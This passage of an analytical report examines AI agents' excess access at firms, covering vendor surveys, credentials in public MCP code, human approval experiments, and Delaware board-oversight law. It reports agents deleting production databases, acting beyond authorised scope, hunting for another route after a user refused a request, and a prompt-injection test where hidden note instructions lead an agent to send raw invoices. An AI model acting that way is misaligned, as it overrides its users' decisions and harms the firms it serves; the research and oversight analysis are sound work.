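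If 20% of teams without a target have an agent that can delete production data, the firm would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. This assumes a 5% significance level. Only a very large company has that many teams, but several smaller ones could pool their records. They would have to keep the supplier's default settings the same for both groups, since a change in those could easily have a larger effect than the target. A third group could receive the target and time set aside to narrow access, to show whether the harm comes from the target itself or from the lack of time.

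Amazon and Meta could get a rougher answer from records they may already have. They could check whether teams that competed hard on the leaderboards gave their agents broader access than other teams did, and whether those teams narrowed it after the leaderboards closed. The comparison would not be conclusive, because costs and security rules changed at about the same time. But if the competitive teams' access had been similar to other teams' throughout, the leaderboards would be an unlikely cause.

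## Surveys and measurements of what agents can reach

Firms rarely publish records of what their agents can reach, so most figures come from surveys of managers and security staff. Researchers have measured some things directly, such as the keys that public software uses and the requests that people approve. These measurements depend less on what people believe about their own firms, but they mostly cover different people and systems from those in the surveys.

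### Five surveys of firms

Five surveys published in 2026, each funded by a company that sells security or management products for agents, asked about agents' access or about incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group that promotes good security practice, ran one for Token Security, summarised in its *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), and one for Aembit, reported in Baron (2026). Teleport (2026) hired a research firm to interview infrastructure and security leaders, and Gravitee (2026) published its own report. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed IT and security leaders for Cequence Security.

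| Sponsor | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 respondents | Did the firm have an AI agent incident in the past year? | 65% yes |
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | Do agents often receive more access than they need? | 74% agree |
| Gravitee | 919 people in leadership and technical roles | Did the firm have, or suspect, a security or privacy incident involving agents in the past year? | 88% yes |
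| Teleport | 205 leaders at US firms with 500 or more employees | Has the firm had, or does it suspect, an AI-related incident? | 35% confirmed, 24% suspected |
| Cequence | 202 leaders at firms with 1,000 or more employees | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access? | 29% with measurable harm, 36% near misses |

The size of Gravitee's sample is uncertain. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, 919 people took part in the main survey, and a polling firm separately questioned 750 technology executives in the US and UK. Gravitee's press release mentions only the 750 executives and presents the 88% figure as a result from that group.

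### Why the incident rates differ

Much of the gap between 65% and 88% comes from what each survey counted. Gravitee counted suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. Teleport's rate is 59% with suspected incidents and 35% without them. At the same ratio, about 52% of Gravitee's respondents would have had a confirmed incident. Gravitee's later press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), apparently uses the same answers but describes them as "breaches and data leaks", omitting the word "suspected".

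The two rates of 65% match only by coincidence. The Cloud Security Alliance asked about incidents in the past year. TechInformed reports that EMA asked about any action outside an agent's intended scope or authorised access, and that more than half of the firms that said yes had caught the problem before it did material damage. Both Teleport's and EMA's rates fall to about a third if we count only confirmed incidents in Teleport's survey and only measurable harm in EMA's. These lower rates still measure different things, because Teleport's "AI in infrastructure" also covers tools for compliance and for running systems from a chat window, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

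Chance explains little of the difference. For a random sample of n firms, the 95% margin of error on a share p is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a sample of 205 firms, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points either way. Teleport's 59% is therefore compatible with EMA's 65%, but not with 88%.

The formula is valid only if every firm was equally likely to answer, and these firms were not a random sample. If 40% of all firms have had an incident, and those firms are three times as likely as the others to take part in a survey about AI security, the survey will report a rate of 67%. Questioning 10,000 firms would shrink the margin of error to one point but would not reduce this bias. The bias could also run the other way, since a firm that has had an embarrassing accident may decline to take part, and a firm that keeps no logs may not know it had one.

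Online surveys also attract careless and fake answers. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) recruited developers who use coding agents and offered them $6 each. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. The discarded submissions included 251 that were completed too quickly, 43 duplicates, and 5 from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. Baron's account of the Aembit survey describes no such screening.

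The sponsors sell remedies for the problem, so they have a reason to prefer questions that make it look large. Aembit helped write the questionnaire for its survey. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and although 74% of respondents agreed that agents often get too much access, 53% of all respondents agreed only "somewhat". Some 32% said they could distinguish an agent's activity from a person's "very clearly", and the executive summary describes the other 68% as unable to do so clearly, including anyone who gave a milder yes. But Baron also reports answers that make firms look careful, such as the 69% who said they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever started it.

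### Does excess access cause 4.5 times the incidents?

Teleport found that 76% of firms with "over-privileged" AI had confirmed or suspected incidents, compared with 17% of firms that gave AI only the access it needed, a practice called least privilege. In *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) concludes that least privilege can cut incidents by up to 4.5 times. If that were true, a firm could prevent more than three-quarters of its incidents by fixing its permissions.

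Neither Teleport's press release nor Pitts gives the size of the two groups, but the other figures allow an estimate. If the groups make up the whole sample, about 71% of firms must be in the over-privileged group to produce the overall rate of 59%. That is close to the 70% who said that AI had more access than a person in the same role would get, so Teleport may have formed its groups from that one question. If so, the "least privilege" group would include firms that give AI as much access as an employee, which is often more than a task requires.

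On this estimate, the smaller group contains about 60 firms, 10 of which had an incident. With so few firms, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 2.5 to 8, even if the sample were random, but a gap this large is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference could arise without excess access causing the incidents. After an accident, a firm investigates and discovers how much its AI could reach, while a firm that has had no accident may never look and may honestly report that access is narrow. Firms with good logs could also discover more incidents and more unnecessary permissions. Teleport counted suspected incidents, and someone who already thinks the AI has too much access is more likely to suspect it when something breaks. But some firms will have narrowed access because of an incident, which would raise the rate in the low-access group and make the difference smaller.

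Heavy use of AI is another possible cause. A firm that runs AI throughout its systems has more chances of an accident and probably also grants broader access. Teleport also found that 72% of firms confident in their AI deployments had incidents, compared with 33% of the rest, and Pitts gives a similar explanation for that result. He suggests that confident firms are more likely to have deployed complex agents that they haven't properly secured. He does not apply this reasoning to the firms with over-privileged AI.

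Heavy use alone could explain the whole gap only if it were far more common in the over-privileged group. If access made no difference, and 85% of heavy users but only 10% of light users had incidents, heavy users would have to make up 88% of the over-privileged group and 9% of the other. Such an extreme split is unlikely, so access probably matters. Wang and colleagues' controlled reconstructions are better evidence for this. Teleport's survey can't establish how much harm least privilege would prevent in a real firm.

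### Confidence and checking

In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said their agents received access limited to the task. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) treats the 32.7% as the share that had "actually done the work". That reading is too generous, because those respondents were also describing their own firms and nobody inspected their agents' permissions.

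If 94% of firms are confident and 67.3% do not limit access to the task, at least 61% must be in both groups. But 38.1% of firms give agents broad access and review it periodically. Managers there might have looked at the access and decided the agents needed it, which would justify some confidence. Without those firms, about 28% remain. At these firms, agents have broad access that is rarely or never reviewed, agents have the full permissions of whoever deployed them, or there is no consistent process. At least 22% of all firms must therefore be confident without limiting access to the task or reviewing it periodically, and their confidence is harder to explain.

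Other surveys also found confidence alongside gaps in oversight. In the survey for Token Security, 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. Both can be true, because a firm has to search for unknown agents to find them. In Baron's survey, 57% were at least moderately confident that agents had clear identities and suitable access. A third did not know how often their firm replaced the agents' credentials, and another 9% said it rarely or never did.

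Firms were much less confident in a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) conducted for Strata Identity, in which 84% doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. Both the respondents and the question were different. Asking about an audit encourages people to think about what they could prove to an outsider, whereas people asked about confidence can rely on the existence of a policy. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, made a similar point about the 94%, telling SecureWorld that such confidence usually reflects compliance, meaning that staff have followed a process and agreed to a list of rules.

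This confidence could come from drift or from managers not knowing what a key can do. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because none included a question about what respondents based their confidence on.

Some answers suggest that firms do care about security. In EMA's survey, 67.8% said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped an agent's deployment. SecureWorld presents this as a sign that governance arrives late, but it also means that reviewers in most of these firms have used their power to hold up a launch at least once. Security concerns were also the leading reason for stalled or abandoned pilots. Firms seem worse at reviewing access after launch. Only 34.2% check an agent's authorisation when it acts, and only 21% of the firms in the Token Security survey have a formal process for retiring agents.

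### Who is responsible for access

Baron asked which team has the main responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach:

| Team | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Security | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% |
| IT | 19% |
| Identity and access management | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% |

The table shows that firms have not settled on a common owner for AI agent identity and access. One firm may give the job to its security team and another to its developers, so Baron's heading for this result, "No Single Team Owns AI Agent Identity and Access", doesn't necessarily mean that ownership is unclear within each firm. Only 9% said that they had no owner.

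There is also some evidence of confusion inside firms. In the same survey, 63% of respondents agreed that teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently, and 15% did not know who would be responsible if an agent did something unintended. Some of that 15% may have jobs that don't involve agents.

EMA found that the chief information or technology officer approves agents for production in 54.5% of firms, and the security chief in 15.8%. Technology chiefs often have adoption goals to meet, so in many firms the person who wants the agent launched also decides whether it is ready. Similarly, Uber's head of test operations also had the duties of a safety manager. Technology chiefs may still consult security staff first, and many seem to, since 67.8% of firms have had delayed or cancelled deployments.

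Baron's survey also suggests that teams may borrow credentials to save time. About a third of respondents did not know how long it takes to set up and maintain an agent's authentication, the process by which it proves its identity to other systems. Among those who gave an estimate, 40% said four days or more. An engineer with a deadline can avoid that work by letting the agent use an existing account. 43% of firms report having agents that use shared service accounts, and 31% report having agents that act under a person's identity. Baron calls such shortcuts pragmatic, but did not ask whether time was the reason for them.

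### Keys in public code

Some researchers have studied the software that connects agents to other systems. Much of it follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a set of tools, such as searching a database or editing a GitHub project. The server usually needs a credential for the service that the tools use.

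For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 public GitHub repositories that seemed to contain MCP servers, then used a language model to check the introductory file in each. About 30% turned out not to contain real servers. Of the remaining servers, 53% used static keys, which work until somebody replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a user grant a program its own separate access and withdraw it.

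The 53% may be too low, because another 26.4% of servers mentioned credentials of a kind the model could not identify. The true share could be as high as about 79%. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells access controls for agents, but he describes his method in detail and admits where the model performed poorly. He also tried to find out which servers could change data as well as read it, but concluded that the introductory files did not contain enough information.

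That missing information is needed to judge how much damage an agent could do. A static key can have narrow permissions, and a user can grant broad access through OAuth. The PocketOS key was dangerous mainly because it could delete volumes, although a short-lived key might have expired before the agent found it. Skverer's figures show that long-lived keys are the usual way of connecting agents, but not how many of those keys are too powerful. The figures are also based on servers' instructions to users, and a careful firm can supply a narrower key than those instructions suggest.

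*MAP* (2026) comes closer to measuring excess access by comparing the rights requested in the setup instructions for MCP database servers with the operations in each server's code. A server that only produces reports needs to read data, but its credential may also let it alter or delete tables. Of 254 repositories, 46 (18.1%) contained credentials written directly into the files, including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which hold everything needed to open a database. Some may open only sample databases, but anyone can read a public repository, and developers who copy the files pick up the practice of writing credentials into them.

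### How people use approval steps

Firms rely heavily on human approval. In Baron's survey, 53% used it for sensitive actions by agents, second only to policy restrictions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But limiting the number of steps does not limit the damage an agent can do, as the agent at PocketOS needed only one command to delete the database.

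Anthropic's figure of 97% for approved requests doesn't measure how carefully people read the requests. Wu and colleagues asked developers about this and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully review the code that agents write, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 20% of all respondents kept a log of what their agents did.

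Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. A warning email or training course after an accident would therefore probably have little effect, although a survey at one point in time cannot show what training would change.

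*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. We can't tell whether 80 is a lot without knowing how many users have automatic approval switched on.

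Users who switch approvals off may still be watching the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can be a sensible way to catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but not one that deletes a database in seconds.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that people who keep clicking "allow" on permission requests may be tired, so a tool should not treat those clicks as permission for future actions. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent kept looking for another way to do the same thing.

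### Experiments on harmful requests

Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. The study remains the most direct test of whether people catch a harmful request after many harmless ones. Smaller experiments by other researchers help explain why people miss such requests.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a note containing hidden instructions, copies the raw invoices into a file, and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

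Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 | 110 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 | 108 | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rule and a full log | 39 | 105 | 39 seconds |
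| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 | 103 | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved the number of unsafe approvals, and most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but the range of plausible effects includes zero. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The better requests also took twice as long to judge. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) considers a hypothetical system that sends a reviewer 500 requests a day. At 33 seconds each, they would take about four and a half hours. A firm that wants careful approvals therefore has to send far fewer requests or give someone the time to read them. The paper models how reviewers tire rather than measuring it in real people, but it does include a test of judgement. Reviewers labelled 125 actions as risky or not and agreed only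 moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 perfect agreement. If risky and safe labels were equally common, two reviewers would agree on about three actions in four. Some of what an experimenter counts as a mistake may therefore be a difference of opinion.

Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests unsafe and kept each session short, so they did not test fatigue. With the plainest request, their volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. We would expect this gap if people pay less attention when danger is rare, but the studies also had different participants and tasks.

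Letting people write permission rules in advance did not stop agents from overreaching. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds, some of whom could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence. This group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. Their agents carried out 148 actions beyond what the user had requested, and a person had approved 133 of them.

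The evidence from real work is about code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed pull requests from agents and found that their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The agents' changes were not getting smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers may have become complacent, but they may also have learned which tasks agents do well. The higher approval rate alone does not show whether they let more faults through.

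People who check an agent's work can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents, ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Such reviewers can honestly tell a manager that they checked the work even when they missed a defect.

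Controls that don't depend on attention did better. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor to trace each file's history for their approval requests. When they let the monitor block actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

### Firms and agents that nobody has counted

Both the surveys and the measurements show that long-lived keys are common. In Teleport's survey, 67% of firms relied on static credentials for AI, and 53% of the servers Skverer studied used them. People also approve many actions without examining them, according to both their own survey answers and observations of their behavior. Neither kind of evidence shows how much of the access was unnecessary.

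Surveys and measurements both miss some of the riskiest arrangements. Teleport and EMA left out small firms, which may have nobody working on security. Skverer and *MAP* could examine only public code, not the tool servers that firms build for themselves. Firms cannot report agents in a survey if employees run them without telling anyone. No experiment has tested engineers guarding their own production systems with their own jobs at stake.

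Cloud providers could fill part of this gap. They can see what each key permits and which of those permissions anyone has used, so they could publish how much unused access their customers' keys carry, including the keys of small firms. But they would have trouble telling agents from people, because so many agents use a person's credentials.

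## What boards see and what courts require of them

The people who give an AI agent its credentials usually work several levels below the board of directors. Directors appoint and supervise the senior executives, and they meet only occasionally. The board of the aircraft maker Boeing met at least every two months, according to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a court decision that draws on the board's own papers. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, deleted a live database in nine seconds. A board can't issue keys or check an agent's commands, so directors have to rely on the conditions they set for managers.

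### What a board can do about access

Directors can limit the risks managers may take. For example, the board of the invented booking firm could rule that no agent may hold a key to both the live database and its backups. Engineers could comply in several ways, and an auditor could check whether they had.

A committee usually then has to follow up. Henderson and Smith report in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* that 17% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, have a technology committee. Most companies instead assign AI to an existing committee, usually the audit committee.

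The committee can demand prompt notice of accidents and regular reports, such as a quarterly list of every agent that can delete production data. Boeing aimed to tell its directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

Boards also influence how firms reward executives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a board may undermine its own limit on agents' access if it rewards the technology chief for the number of teams using agents.

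Finally, directors can question management. For example, a director at Knight Capital who didn't know how the order router worked could still have asked what would happen if it malfunctioned.

### Why counts of board oversight disagree

Outsiders rarely learn whether boards do any of this, so analysts count what companies disclose, often in proxy statements, the documents that shareholders receive before an annual meeting. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from the investor advisory firm ISS, covers 3,048 US companies, from the largest to fairly small ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*, from the related business ISS-Corporate, gives separate figures for the S&P 500. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, written for the advisory firm Glass Lewis, examines the S&P 100, a group of very large companies within the S&P 500. Henderson and Smith, of the accounting and consulting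 firm EY, counted directors with AI experience.

| Companies | What they disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 8% (245 companies) |
| S&P 500, 2025 | Board oversight of AI | 22% |
| S&P 100, 2025 | Board oversight of AI | 54% |
| 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | At least one director with AI skills | 16% |
| S&P 500, 2026 | At least one director with AI experience | 37% |
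| S&P 500, 2026 | AI experience, as a share of all directors | 5% |

Company size could explain most of the gap in board oversight. If 22% of the S&P 500, or about 110 companies, disclosed such oversight, and 54 of those were in the S&P 100, then 56 of the other 400 companies (14%) would have disclosed it. ISS-Corporate also gives a figure of 6% for the Russell 3000, a much broader index. If that figure describes only companies outside the S&P 500, about 260 companies across the two groups would have disclosed oversight, close to the 245 that ISS counted.

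The figures for AI expertise differ partly because one is a share of companies and another is a share of directors. If the average S&P 500 board has 11 members and 5% of all directors have AI experience, there is about one such director for every two boards. Some boards have more than one, so the share of boards with at least one can be lower than half, at 37%. The year also matters, because in 2022 only 11% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director.

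How an analyst defines board oversight of AI could also change the results. Citigroup's proxy statement, as Wenger quotes it, says that a committee "reviews trends", including AI, and receives information about the bank's approach to generative AI. Lockheed Martin's says that the full board has primary oversight of AI and that three committees handle parts of it. An analyst who required a clear assignment of responsibility might count Lockheed but not Citigroup.

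ISS's data can't establish its conclusion that most of these companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum", because a company may have an AI policy and not publish it. A company can also disclose oversight that achieves little. Meta's 2025 proxy statement assigned AI to a board committee, and in March 2026 one of the company's in-house agents gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees. The proxy statement doesn't show whether the committee asked about agents' access, or how carefully.

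### What executives report

An IBM survey gave much higher figures than the counts of disclosures. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that IBM questioned more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. About 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% said it had a dedicated board committee for AI. The answers are self-reported, and many of these organisations would have no reason to file a US proxy statement.

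Eight in ten respondents said that an AI-related incident had reached their "board or C-suite" in the past year. The C-suite means top executives, so this includes incidents that a technology chief handled without telling any director. It also includes leaks and bad decisions by AI systems that were not agents. Only 35% of respondents said they ran agents in production, so at least 45% must have reported an incident while running no agents in production.

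Forty percent of the organisations that had an incident changed their AI policy in response. The other 60% may have ignored a warning or fixed a minor fault that did not require a new policy. IBM sells AI systems and tools for governing them, so it benefits if executives think their policies are inadequate.

The survey gives better evidence of confusion below the board. When IBM asked who was responsible for harm caused by agents, the most common answer was the chief information or technology officer, named by only 17% of respondents. Just 37% had a board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in AI governance could cost them. Many boards may therefore have accepted responsibility for AI risk without knowing how large that risk is or which executive to question about it.

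### The duty of oversight

Court cases provide more detail, because shareholders of a Delaware company can obtain some of its internal records before they sue. Delaware law requires directors to act with care and loyalty. Many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even extreme carelessness. Shareholders who want damages therefore usually have to prove disloyalty, which includes knowingly neglecting the job.

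A claim that directors neglected to supervise the company is called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 decision involving a company of that name. Shareholders can bring it on two grounds:

- **No reporting system.** The directors made no real attempt to set up a system that would tell them about serious risks.
- **Ignored warnings.** The directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by disregarding clear warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

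On either ground, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A court can infer this knowledge from a sustained or systematic failure. Directors who tried to supervise the company but did it badly are not liable.

Shareholders also face a procedural barrier because the company is the injured party, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf without asking the board only if they show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Courts decide this before trial and assume that the shareholders' specific allegations are true, so a court that lets a claim proceed has not found that the directors did anything wrong.

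### How courts have applied the duty

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts how Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had to recall all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak. Three customers died, and there was no record that the board had ever discussed the company's growing food safety problems, according to Mondaq. Managers reported to the board on operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court held that this was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical" (JD Supra). Complying with food safety regulations was not enough either, because it did not show that the board had its own way of monitoring safety (Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019)). The court let the claim against the directors proceed.

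In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most such cases first, let a claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The directors settled on terms that, according to Zurn, included a $237.5 million payment to the company, a new board committee on aerospace safety and regular safety reports to the board.

A 2023 case against McDonald's extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. Millard, Frank and colleagues, in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*, describe allegations that David Fairhurst, the company's former head of personnel, consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court let the claim against him proceed but dismissed the claims against the directors five weeks later, according to Goodwin (2023). Technology chiefs, who often approve AI agents for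 production, are also officers and may have to report a serious warning to the board even if the directors never ask for it.

The closest precedent for AI agents is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al.* (2022). It concerns SolarWinds, whose software had access to its customers' computer systems. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds shares lost almost 40% of their value.

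According to the shareholders' complaint, the full SolarWinds board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months before it learned of the attack. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 and added cybersecurity to its written duties that April, but received no further briefing. Anyone who measured board oversight by counting disclosures could have counted this as oversight.

The court called cybersecurity "mission critical" for a company like SolarWinds but still dismissed the claim. The company had at least a minimal reporting system, the directors had not ignored any sufficiently clear warning, and nobody had credibly alleged that they let the company break the law. How much to spend on stopping criminals was a business decision, which courts are reluctant to second-guess.

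Justice Morgan Zurn applied the same distinction when she dismissed a second claim against Boeing's directors in August 2026. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight because workers had removed four bolts and not replaced them. The shareholders listed 95 pages of reports to the board about inexperienced staff, defective parts and poor records, and argued that nearly all were red flags. Boeing's lawyers replied that the term loses its meaning if it applies to every report.

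Zurn agreed with them. A red flag must reach the directors and make the need to act so clear that ignoring it would mean consciously neglecting their duty. It must also point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Most of the reports described general risks, and many described what managers were doing about them. One recurring problem was that employees wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. According to the 2023 report, efforts to fix this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But Zurn found that managers were working on it and that the report did not call for board action.

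A 2025 decision about Regions Bank was less favourable to directors. Yim, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the court held several warnings could together amount to a red flag. The board had not ignored the warnings, but it had let illegal practices continue for a year and a half while it planned how to replace the revenue. The court treated this delay as possible evidence of bad faith.

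### Claims over AI

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers at Akerman wrote in June that there was still no final decision (*Operational AI Washing*, Law360), and no later ruling appears to have changed this.

Shareholders have begun to sue directors over AI, but not over the access companies give AI agents. The D&O Diary (2026) describes a suit filed in April in a California federal court against current and former directors and officers of Adobe, after other plaintiffs accused the company of violating their copyrights. A later D&O Diary post covers a similar suit from June against directors and officers of Microsoft, which shareholders accuse of misleading them about whether its AI training complied with copyright law.

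In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI will not change the legal standard. But he expects courts to look for new kinds of proof, such as minutes of substantive discussions and records of how often a board reviewed its AI systems.

### Applying the test to the booking firm

Suppose the booking firm is a Delaware company with outside shareholders. Its audit committee hears a cybersecurity briefing once a year, but nobody has told the directors about agents. An agent deletes the live database and its backups, and the firm loses half its value.

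The shareholders would argue that the board had no reporting system. The firm could point to the yearly briefing, and SolarWinds' directors won with little more than that. The shareholders would reply that bookings are mission critical and that managers alone decided whether to mention agents, as Blue Bell's managers did with food safety. But Blue Bell was subject to food safety law, while the booking firm broke no law by losing its own records. The directors also didn't know that agents could reach the database, so they couldn't have consciously ignored the danger. A court would probably dismiss the claim.

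The result might be different for a company whose agents adjusted patients' prescription doses. If its board had received no reports on patient safety, the case would look much more like *Marchand*.

Suppose the booking firm also stores customers' passport details, and a privacy law requires it to restrict access to them. In March the security chief tells the audit committee that an agent's key gives it access to the passport records, in breach of that law. In May the committee learns that an agent has published 200 of the records by mistake. According to the minutes, nobody asked a question or requested a fix at either meeting. In September an agent publishes all of the records, and the firm has to pay a large fine.

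This claim would have a much better chance because the directors saw both warnings, the firm was breaking the law, and the later harm was the kind they had been warned about. The shareholders would still have to show that enough of the directors knew. If the board has nine members and only the three on the audit committee heard the warnings, the shareholders might fail at the procedural barrier.

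How the directors responded would matter more than whether the response worked. If they had asked for a plan in March and managers had been slowly replacing keys ever since, the Boeing decision suggests that a court would dismiss the claim. If they had knowingly put off the fix because the agent was saving money, the Regions Bank decision suggests that the claim might proceed. If the two warnings had concerned only lost bookings, with no law broken, the claim would be largely untested, since as of 2022 no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

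### Whether the duty changes what boards do

The judge who decided *Caremark* called a claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Critics can argue that directors have little to fear from a claim that so rarely succeeds. Such claims are even harder to win over AI agents, because giving an agent a credential with broad access is usually legal, and courts leave business risks to the board.

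The duty also gives directors little reason to ask for details. Boeing's directors received reports that the aviation regulator had taken formal action against the company. The shareholders linked these actions to missing records of removed parts, the same kind of lapse that preceded the panel's failure. Zurn rejected this argument partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the actions were about. A report that says only "three AI incidents under review" would protect directors in the same way, but would be almost useless for supervising agents.

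The argument for the duty is that it works mainly through fear of a lawsuit and through settlements. Courts have declined to dismiss some oversight claims, including those in the Regions Bank case and those involving Teligent in September 2025 (Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026)) and eXp World Holdings in January 2026 (Hanley, in *Chancery Court*). After the 2021 decision, Boeing's new safety committee met at least 23 times in about two and a half years, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. But Boeing had also made agreements with prosecutors and the aviation regulator, so this activity cannot be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

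Courts also have a good reason to be lenient. If shareholders could use every frank report as evidence of disloyalty, directors would ask for fewer frank reports. Zurn's decision protects boards that ask about problems.

Directors' duty of oversight has probably changed what boards discuss more than how their firms operate. Boeing's directors heard about poor records year after year, and workers still removed four bolts without recording it. A specific legal requirement would have more effect on agents' access. If a regulator required firms to cap what an agent can delete, as the SEC requires brokers to cap their orders, the cap would no longer be a matter of business judgment. Directors who knowingly let the firm ignore it would be letting the firm break the law. Someone would still have to test the cap, as Knight Capital's failure showed.

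### AI specialists or better reports

Some investors and advisers want more directors who understand AI. A specialist might notice that describing an agent as "a tool for staging" leaves out which systems its key gives access to. The Boeing settlement similarly committed the company to at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety.

But a disclosed "AI skill" may have little to do with agents' access. A director who has run or invested in an AI business may know less about access credentials and backups than an experienced bank auditor. A single specialist can also give the other directors an excuse to stop asking questions. In the five sectors where ISS found AI skills most often, about 400 boards had at least one such director, but only 128 had two or more. ISS calls this reliance on one person a risk. Henderson and Smith add that technology is changing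 too fast for qualifications to be enough, and recommend training for the whole board and independent outside advice.

ISS also found that more companies disclosed an AI-skilled director (16%) than an AI policy (9%). In the leading sectors, the two tended to occur together. These directors may encourage boards to adopt policies, or companies that depend heavily on AI may be more likely to have both.

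A more basic problem is that directors may not know what an agent's key can do, and better reports would address this. An AI specialist on PocketOS's board would have been as unaware as its founder unless somebody had checked what the key allowed. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors need a named manager responsible for the system, regular reports on its performance and limits, and a reliable way for warnings to reach them, but do not need to master how a model works.

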